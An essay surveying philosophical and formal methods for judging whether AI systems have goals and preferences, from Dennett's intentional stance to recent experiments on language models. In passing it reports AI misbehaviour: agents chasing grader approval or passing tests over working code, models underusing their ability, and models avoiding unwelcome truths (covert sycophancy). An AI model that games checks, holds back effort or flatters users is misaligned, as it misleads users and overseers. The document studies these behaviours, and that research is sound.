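The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that sensible behaviour isn't enough to show intelligence. Block imagined a huge team of programmers writing out every sensible conversation up to a certain length and storing the list in a machine. When you type something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the way yours has, and prints the next line. It could discuss its hopes for the weekend as sensibly as a person does. But it only looks things up, and Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

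The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a list. If a conversation has 200 words, and each word could sensibly be followed by three others, the list needs 3²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁵, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett makes a related point about brains, without mentioning Block. A small increase in what a system can do tends to multiply the internal complexity it needs, so anything as compact and versatile as a brain must rely on some efficient, reusable principles. Behaviour that stays sensible across a vast range of situations is therefore excellent evidence that the system isn't using a list.

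However, Block's objection is about what it is to have beliefs and goals, and a machine that is impossible to build can still be a counterexample to a definition. If wanting something is just being predictable from the intentional stance, then Block's machine wants things. Dennett's theory implies this conclusion, which most people won't accept. The objection is much less effective against the weaker view that successful prediction is evidence of goals.

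Memorised lists are also a practical worry when the range of situations is small. An agent that solves fifty published programming problems may have memorised the solutions. Fifty new problems would better test whether its goal is to write working code.

### Function as interpretation

The design stance depends on knowing what things are for. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that we work out these functions by interpretation, the same way we work out goals.

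In 1900 divers found a complicated set of bronze gears in an ancient Greek shipwreck. It came with no instructions, but the gears turn at rates that match what the Greeks knew about the planets. We can infer that it was almost certainly a model of the heavens because it would have made a good one. By the same reasoning, if something would pit cherries very badly, that is evidence that it isn't a cherry-pitter. Similarly, biologists who ask why a bird lays four eggs start by assuming that four is better for it than three or five, then look for the reason.

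Dennett thinks we work out what an artifact is for in the same way that we work out what an agent wants. We look for a job the artifact would do well, or an aim that would make the agent's actions sensible. This makes the step from function to goal smaller than it is on accounts that rely on history. A can opener has a function but no goal, because "it is for opening cans" already predicts everything it does. A system starts to look as if it has a goal when we can no longer predict its behaviour by listing the jobs of its parts, and have to ask what it would be rational for the whole system to do.

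The method works quite well on the chatbot that a school used as an algebra tutor. Someone who had no record of its training, and saw only its flattery and the teasers that ended its replies, could infer that its purpose was to hold people's attention, because it was much better at that than at teaching.

But Dennett also says that users decide what an artifact is for, and that the inventor is just another user. An old computer can become a boat anchor, for example. An artifact's function can therefore differ from what it does best. A fertility talisman makes a much better paperweight than a fertility aid, but its users have settled that it is for fertility. What a thing would be good at is evidence of its function, but other evidence can outweigh it.

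### Borrowed purposes

The philosopher John Searle distinguished original from derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. The words on a shopping list are about milk only because a person uses them that way, so their intentionality is derived, while the shopper's own thought about milk has original intentionality. Applied to goals, the objection is that a chess program's aim of winning derives from its programmers and users, and that without them there would only be changing voltages.

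Dennett replies that we are in the same position as the machine. Natural selection designed us to preserve our genes, so our purposes are no more original than a robot's. Looking inside a person for the original meaning doesn't help, since whatever we found there would need interpreting too. For example, Dennett once umpired a baseball game and signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't say, and chose "safe" because he was better at talking than at hand signals.

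The comparison with natural selection is doubtful because natural selection, unlike a programmer, has no purposes to pass on. Still, Searle's objection is also hard to apply to trained systems. Nobody wanted the CoinRun player to ignore the coin and run to the right, so if going right is a goal at all, it didn't come from the player's makers. Dennett allows for this in the case of robots. A robot's design may change in response to its surroundings in ways that its designers didn't foresee, and then the designers' account of what it is trying to do is useful evidence but not conclusive.

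DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* gives a version of the objection that suits language models better. The models' sentences may seem to express intentions because people with intentions wrote the text the models learned from. This may well be true of what the sentences mean, but it leaves open whether a model that acts on the world pursues anything, because we judge that by what the model does when something gets in its way.

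### What successful prediction licenses

Two recent papers draw very different conclusions about AI from Dennett's work. In one, Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. They note that people adopt it easily. Viewers of a famous animation saw pursuit and fear in the movements of a few triangles and circles, and users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding because of superficial cues. They conclude that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency we attribute to them.

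List thinks there is good reason to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. Unlike Dennett, List treats the success of the intentional stance only as evidence of agency, though the evidence is especially good when no other explanation works. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability itself.

Freire and colleagues describe something close to Dennett's 1971 position. By 1981 he held that we do learn something about a system when the stance succeeds in predicting its behaviour. The examples Freire and colleagues give show that people adopt the stance too readily, but a stance that is easy to adopt can still predict badly. A user who thought that ELIZA wanted to understand them would soon make bad predictions about it, and would do better with a list of its rules.

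List's version also deals better with Block's machine than Dennett's does, because it can treat the machine as a case in which good evidence misleads us, like a driving licence that belongs to someone who has forgotten how to drive. But List's version needs a further account of what goals are, and it defines desires partly in terms of representations, so the inside of the system matters after all. The claim about *many* AI systems also needs to be supported one system at a time, by comparing predictions that mention goals with predictions that don't. Researchers have since developed Bayesian and causal versions of the stance to make these comparisons.

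DeVita thinks that interpretationism attributes far too many mental states. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner by saying it wants to find the dust, but in DeVita's view that explanation doesn't match reality. Similarly, Deep Blue, the chess computer, may be processing data rather than pondering moves. People evolved to read the minds of creatures with nervous systems like their own, and a fluent chatbot triggers that ability in a situation it didn't evolve for.

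This is a fair warning about first impressions, but it doesn't explain why an attribution would keep making correct predictions in new situations. The fact that Deep Blue processes data also doesn't rule out that it tries to win. As List notes, people are biophysical systems too, and describing them that way doesn't make it wrong to say that they want things. DeVita's better point is that words such as "desire" lead people to expect features of human psychology, such as feelings, that an AI system may not have. The philosopher David Chalmers would avoid this by speaking of "quasi-desires", which play some of the same role in explaining behaviour.

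DeVita proposes dropping psychological words. Instead of a desire, a system would have a "D-state", in which it matches a query against its stored information, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal, and returns the top one. But this definition already uses the word "goal", so we would still have to find out whether a coding agent ranks its options by how well the code works or by how much the grader will like it.

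## Formal tests that compare a goal-seeking model with a mechanical one

Any record of behaviour can be fitted by a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to doing anything else. The system then counts as having maximised its utility perfectly, whether it is a coding agent, a thermostat or a falling stone. Finding a utility function that fits everything a coding agent has done therefore doesn't show how it ranks its options, and is no evidence that it has a goal. Dennett's lectern can be given a desire to stay put in the same way.

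Any measure of goal-directedness has to avoid this triviality problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to do so. Researchers can leave the system's own actions out of the utility function, so that only results in the world count, or they can penalise complicated utility functions. The penalty achieves less than one would expect, even though a function that merely lists what the stone did is as long as the list and would be penalised for its length.

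### Why simplicity doesn't settle what a system wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p* turns the reward function into a policy π, including any mistakes the agent makes. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the behaviour when *p*(*R*) = π. The paper is about humans, who make systematic mistakes, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being human.

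An observer sees only π and has to work back to *p* and *R*. Three pairs always fit:

- The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner follows π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

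Any sensible pairing of a goal with a way of pursuing it has an opposite that explains the behavior equally well. A coding agent that wants the tests to pass and is good at getting what it wants behaves exactly like one that wants them to fail and always picks the action least likely to make them fail.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the three contrived pairs in the list. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given any pair that explains the behaviour, a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces π. Other short instructions turn π into each of the three pairs. If all these instructions take up *c* bits, none of the three pairs can be more than *c* bits longer than the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove,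 that a sensible explanation of a person is much longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

More observation wouldn't help, since the observer in the argument already knows the system's policy π completely. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can infer what a system wants only if we also assume something about its wants or its rationality that we didn't learn by observing it.

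This problem affects prediction less than it affects the search for a system's true preferences. Researchers usually see a system in a few situations and want to know what it will do in others. They can predict how it will behave on new jobs from "it wants the tests to pass and is fairly competent", but not from "it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does". The tests researchers have proposed for goals therefore assume some competence at the start, and most then check whether a goal predicts more than some rival explanation does.

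### Five rooms with a lit door

Suppose a system passes through five rooms. Each room has four doors, one with a lamp above it, and the lamp's position changes from room to room. The system goes through the lit door in all five rooms.

If the system seeks lamps and picks the lit door 90 percent of the time, the probability of this result is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it has a separate habit for each room, unrelated to lamps, the probability is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. The result is therefore about 605 times as likely if the system seeks lamps.

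How much we should conclude from this depends on what we thought before. If we gave odds of only 1 to 99 that the system was a lamp-seeker, the new odds are 605 to 99, or a probability of 86 percent. But that assumes the lamp was the only goal we considered. If we split the same 1 percent equally among four goals, and the other three would have led the system to other doors, the lamp starts at a quarter of 1 percent and ends up at 60 percent. With a thousand such goals, it would end up below 1 percent. Splitting the prior probability this way solves the triviality problem, because someone who allows every imaginable goal has to start each one with almost no probability.

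But separate habits are a weak alternative to the goal. A single reflex, "turn towards the light and walk", predicts the same five choices as the goal. If the reflex is just as reliable and starts with the same 1 percent probability, the goal and the reflex each end up at about 46 percent, and the separate habits make up the rest. A hundred more rooms of the same kind would leave the goal and the reflex equally probable.

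To distinguish the goal-seeking model from the mechanical one, we need a room where they predict different behaviour. We could put a sheet of glass in front of the lit door and leave a dark passage around it. A lamp-seeker that knows the layout should take the passage, while a system with only a light-following reflex should walk into the glass. If the lamp-seeker would go around nine times in ten and the reflex system only once in ten, a single successful detour makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the goal. Someone could then add a rule to the reflex for following walls when blocked, and we would need a detour that the new rule can't solve. Each added rule makes the mechanical description longer, while "it wants to reach the lamp" stays the same length.

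### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They describe a device by how its inputs lead to its outputs, and an agent by the utility function it optimises. Let *M*_d be the probability that devices would produce the observed behaviour, averaged over all the devices under consideration, and *M*_g the same average for agents with different goals. Starting from equal odds,

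P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Each agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. Orseau and colleagues average over values of ε, so they don't have to decide in advance how competent the agent is. In the five rooms, this lowers the lamp-seeker's 0.59 to 1/6, because the average includes lamp-seekers that rarely take a best action. With equal starting odds and four goals on the list, the probability that the system is an agent is still 98 percent. Much of the difference from 60 percent comes from the starting odds.

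They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agents on their list each wanted to reach one of the balloons. The devices were tables that gave a next move for each combination of the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle, and there are about 10¹⁴ of these. Converted from logarithms, some of the results were:

| What the triangle did | Odds |
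|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | More than 100 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon provides more evidence than the efficient one to the magenta balloon because it was longer and gave more chances to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

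The result can depend heavily on how the researchers define an agent. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it, and went to a different one. The test strongly favored the device explanation when agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but it favored the agent explanation by an even larger margin when they could occasionally change goals.

The thermostat is a borderline case on this approach, as Orseau and colleagues note, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". For AlphaGo's policy network, the goal-seeking description is clearly shorter. The network can play Go well without looking ahead, but describing it as a device means listing an enormous number of weights, while "it wants to win" is a few words.

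In its most general form, the method would consider every possible computer program as a device and give shorter programs more weight. But a program can contain a planner, so every agent can also be described as a device, with the planner adding a fixed length to the program. That added length limits how strongly any amount of behaviour can favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. The contrast between an agent and a device is therefore between two ways of describing a system, and its size depends on how heavily the method penalises computation.

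### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper criticises methods based only on what a system actually does, because an accident can then look like a purpose. Its example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

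They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the ice is made so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, setting off to the right gives it a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese, and setting off to the left gives it a 0.70 chance. If the mouse has time to learn about the ice and switches to setting off left, that is good evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese. A system with only the "turn to the light" reflex would fail a similar test, because it would keep walking towards the lamp even if that took it further away.

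Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

Under this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, although the thermostat together with its designers is. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, with an odd result. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't. Butlin takes nearly the opposite view, that the frozen system is an agent because of how it learned.

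Language-model agents are hard to classify under this scheme. If you tell a coding agent that saving a file now deletes it, it may well copy its work somewhere else first, even though its weights are frozen. That looks like the adaptation the definition requires, but the message is just another input, and the policy that maps inputs to outputs hasn't changed. Whether the agent passes therefore depends on whether we treat the message as information about a changed world or as part of the situation.

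MacDermott and colleagues make a related complaint. Kenton's method needs a causal diagram in which some variables represent the rules by which others behave, but one can draw the same mouse with or without these extra variables. The method finds an agent in only one of the two diagrams. The result also depends on the diagram's level of detail. For a learner made up of an actor and a critic, like the CoinRun player, Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed diagram and only one in a coarser diagram. The two agents are a critic trying to predict reward and an actor trying to follow the critic's advice.

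### How much of the behaviour a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice, they suppose that a system with utility function *U* in situation *s* picks option *d* with probability

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d*′ exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of the option and β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. The formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves a given expected utility, so it builds in as little as possible about how the system works. The score is

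MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of options and the outer average is over what the system really does. It measures how much better the goal predicts the system than random guessing would. For a series of choices, the scores add up.

A mouse that can go in two directions and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. With the best-fitting β, the model also predicts 80 percent, and its average log probability is −0.50, which is 0.19 higher than the −0.69 from random guessing. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. In the five rooms with the lamp, a system that always picks the lit door scores 6.9, or odds of 1,024 to 1 against random choice. These odds are higher than the earlier 605 to 1 because this method fits the competence level to the observed choices instead of fixing it at 90 percent in advance.

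A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects to this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

When researchers don't know the goal, they can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. The triviality problem also arises here if the class includes functions of the system's own actions, because any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for doing what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs, so the goals have to concern something the text brings about.

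The researchers tested the measure on policies in a small grid where wind could blow the player off a cliff. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8 for that goal. When they enlarged the goal to four squares, the best policy's score fell to 18.9, because an easier goal leaves more ways to succeed by accident. But a search over other possible goals found one that scored about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behavior better than the goal the researchers had set.

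A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the actual reward, but 26.1 for the best-fitting alternative. This is probably because the formula assumes that costly mistakes are rare, while a random move is as likely to be a step off the cliff as a harmless wrong turn. A system that is plainly trying to reach the goal can therefore score low because its mistakes don't fit the pattern the formula assumes.

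The score also covers only the situations in which someone measured it. On CoinRun's training levels, where the coin was always at the far right, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would have scored about the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

One test is to give the system what it seems to want and see whether it stops. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome *o* by an action *a* if some other action *a*′ would be at least as good for it, provided that *a*′ were also guaranteed to cause *o*.

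In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would rather keep the garage, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it, although he knew he would.

Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to pay less tax, and wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. For Alice, the set includes all three reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

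We usually can't see how good an action is for an AI system, so a second definition of intention relies on behaviour. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently once someone has guaranteed that outcome. The two definitions provably agree if the system always responds to changes in the best possible way and switches actions only when switching makes it better off.

The behavioural version gives a sensible answer when applied to CoinRun. The player that ignored the coin behaved the same even with a coin right in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't by itself its reason for going right. The player trained with coins in more varied places stopped heading for the end of the level, which suggests that it had been trying to get the coin.

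Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model urged them to call for an ambulance and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended aspirin. It had therefore intended, by the behavioural test, to get the user emergency help. In another conversation, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

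The test gave the wrong result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed what the model did, so by the definition it had intended to give them the knowledge. A much better explanation is that the extra sentence drew the model's attention to what the text was about. It is hard to tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed without also changing how the request sounds.

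The same kind of test could help with a coding agent. If we changed the checker to pass everything, an agent that only wanted the tests to pass could stop, while one that wanted working code should keep fixing the bug. Letting the agent discover the change would be better than announcing it, since an announcement might sound like permission to stop.

### Do language models use their full ability?

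A system can have a goal and pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this without confusing low effort with low ability. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can out of two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and it could average 17 cm if it fully used its skill at measuring blocks. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

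It is hard to determine what a model would achieve if it used its full ability, so Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately. For the tower task, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat any number of times, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

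The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with up to five blocks at a time. Most models fell short of their full ability on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each one. The models are now old, so their scores are poor evidence about current ones.

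A model may score low because it has a second goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and a model that pursues brevity will take too few measurements. It would then score badly because Everitt and colleagues measure only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A high score doesn't rule out a mechanical explanation either, since a habit of measuring everything five times would also produce good towers.

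*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a test in which the goal in the prompt competes with a rival. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, move one square at a time towards a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the goal's location rather than to familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

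They then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key 67 percent of the time, compared with about half the time expected of a model indifferent between the routes. The researchers suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of what it does, and assuming that it is also weakly drawn to keys predicts more.

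### Who writes the list of goals

All of these methods leave it to people to decide which goals to consider, and each takes something else for granted:

| Method | Where the candidate goals come from | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Researchers write a list | The devices on the other list are serious rivals |
| Kenton and colleagues | Researchers choose the variables in the diagram | The system learns of each change and responds as well as it can |
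| MacDermott and colleagues | Researchers choose a utility function, or the outcomes it may depend on | They can run other policies in the same environment |
| Ward and colleagues | Researchers choose which outcomes to guarantee | Guaranteeing an outcome changes nothing else that matters to the system |
| Everitt and colleagues | The prompt states the goal | Success on the parts of a job shows what the model could do on the whole |

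Leaving a goal off the list can be very misleading. Someone who considered only the coin as a possible goal would have concluded the CoinRun player was bad at pursuing its goal. "Go right" became a candidate because people knew where the coin had been during training. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues could test whether a model sought the grader's approval because they knew it had been graded. A system's history is therefore useful even to someone who thinks goals depend only on behaviour, because it suggests which goals to test for.

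Even a good list of candidate goals usually contains several that fit about equally well, because one is a means to another. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome *T* only by affecting *S*, its score for *S* is at least as high as its score for *T*. Suppose a coding agent can satisfy its user only by getting the tests to pass. Then "it wants the tests to pass" will always score at least as high as "it wants to satisfy the user", even if satisfying the user is its actual goal. To tell the two goals apart, researchers need a task where the agent can satisfy the user without passing all the tests. For example, the user could explain that one of the tests is wrong and should not be changed. An agent that wanted to satisfy the user would then write correct code and let that test fail.

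## Preferences inferred from choices

Every method for testing whether a system has a goal starts with a guess about what the goal might be. To study preferences, researchers can instead offer the system many pairs of options and record which it picks.

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from the ones their choices reveal. Someone may say they would rather read than watch television, and then watch television every evening. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to a revealed preference is a choice it has to carry out. A chatbot states a preference when it says it would rather write a poem than sort a list, and reveals one when it picks between the two tasks and has to do the one it picked.

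### Cycles and money pumps

A system's choices fit a single ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that if it picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, it also picks *x* over *z*. When preferences are transitive and cover every pair of options, we can represent them with utilities.

An AI system with circular preferences can lose its user money. Suppose a travel assistant prefers Paris to Oslo, Rome to Paris, and Oslo to Rome, and will spend $10 of its user's money on any swap it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Oslo. A dealer swaps this for a ticket to Paris, then Rome, then Oslo again, and collects $10 each time. The user ends up with the original ticket and $30 less, and the dealer can start again. Economists call this a money pump. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that anyone who trades with such a model could use one to take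 money from its user.

To judge whether a model produces few cycles, we need to know how many chance would produce. Three options make three pairs, and a system that tosses a coin for each pair can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so the system produces a cycle in one triple out of four on average.

A system that always takes whichever option comes first would also produce cycles in a quarter of triples if the options come in random order. But if they always come in alphabetical order, the same system never produces a cycle, so it seems to rank the cities consistently. Transitive choices are good evidence that a system isn't choosing at random, but researchers have to vary the order and wording of the options to find out what the ranking is based on.

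### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, in both orders, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and looked for the values that best fit the model's choices according to

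P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, *x* should win 84 percent of the time.

More capable models were more consistent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed cycles, and the fitted utilities better predicted choices left out of the fitting. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

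These are mostly stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, since no model received what it chose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. But they found no reliable effect when they used the models' preferences as incentives for better work. This isn't decisive, because a model that is already doing its best can't improve in response to an incentive. It remains unclear whether the rankings affect much besides the models' answers to questions about their preferences.

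Forcing a model to choose can also make it look as if it has a preference when it doesn't. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated part of this work but let the model say it was indifferent, and the main findings did not hold up. Perhaps the model usually refuses to rank lives, which a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" would hide. Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions about values and changed only the format, for example by listing the answers in reverse. This often shifted the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey.

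Mazeika and colleagues have a good reply to the worry about option order. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. But it took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. It therefore seems to answer "A" when it ranks the options about equally. Across many models, the utilities also fit better when the researchers averaged over both orders, which treats such answers as indifference. So a model can have preferences and still show order effects, but this reply doesn't help with questions the model would rather not answer.

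### Models that have to do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten companies start work on whatever they picked. Each model named its choice on the first line of its response and went straight on to the task. There were three experiments:

- *Short or long.* The model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
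- *Questions.* The model chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. A language model wrote the rest, which the researchers called "leisure" questions, to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything.
- *Jobs.* The model chose between two pieces of professional work from different sectors. The researchers cut it off after 300 tokens, but it had no way of knowing that they would.

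Models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, for the same amount of output. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. The correlation with capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before they answer, and a less certain 0.58 among nine that don't.

For the other two experiments, Wang and colleagues turned the choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option *i* a strength β_*i*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

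P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_*i* − β_*j*))).

They multiplied each strength by 400/ln 10 to get Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. If two options are *D* points apart, then β_*i* − β_*j* = *D* × ln 10 / 400. Since e^(ln 10) = 10, the formula becomes

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

When two options' scores differ by 600 points, the higher-scoring option should win about 97 percent of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−1.5)) is about 0.97. The gap between a model's most and least favoured kinds of question was typically larger than 600 points.

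Nearly every model chose the leisure questions most often, and all 20 tended to avoid ethical judgments and requests for recommendations. A model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, so style as well as subject may have affected the leisure result.

The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features held constant, a question rated high on this feature scored 310 points below one rated low, so a model offered both would choose the one rated low about 86 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. It matters if a model can choose its own work, but it doesn't show that a model would answer less honestly if it were given only the unwelcome question. Each model rated the questions itself, and the models disagreed somewhat about which truths were unwelcome.

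Different models had similar preferences. When Wang and colleagues compared how pairs of models ranked the kinds of question, the median correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. For job sectors, the median was 0.53. Scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest.

Many models also favoured either the first or the second option because of its position, and the researchers had to correct the scores for this. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest bias, at 964 points on the job tasks. Given two jobs it otherwise ranked equally, it would pick the first 257 times for every time it picked the second. More capable models were more coherent overall, in that they produced fewer cycles, but for the job tasks this trend mostly disappeared once the researchers left out the models with strong position biases.

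Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments that pay people according to their choices, which gives people a reason to choose what they really prefer. The comparison is only partly right, because we already know that people care about money, but a tedious task is a penalty for a model only if the model already disfavours such tasks. The design is still better than just asking the model what it prefers, because the choice determines what the model does next.

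### Token scores as utilities

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token a numerical score. The probability of token *i* is then

P(*i*) = exp(*u*_*i*/τ) / Σ_*j* exp(*u*_*j*/τ),

where *u*_*i* is its score and the temperature, τ, is a setting that makes the output more or less random. Economists use the same formula for people, with *u*_*i* as the utility of an option and τ as the size of the random influences on a choice. They have to estimate a person's utilities, but anyone can read the scores of a model whose weights are public. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the scores as utilities.

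The formula alone can't justify attributing preferences to a model, because it applies to every token the model produces. After "To be or not to", the token "be" has the highest score, but nobody would conclude that the model prefers existing to not existing. Buchanan and Foster accept that more evidence is needed, so they test whether the scores behave as utilities should.

Researchers offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models had to answer with a single token. All of them favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Their choices were also highly transitive, scoring between 0.86 and 1. A random chooser would score 0.5, because the researchers scored only triples in which the first two choices already formed a chain.

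They did much worse when both portfolios were identical, or when the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. A perfect score in each column is 1:

| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical portfolios alike | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
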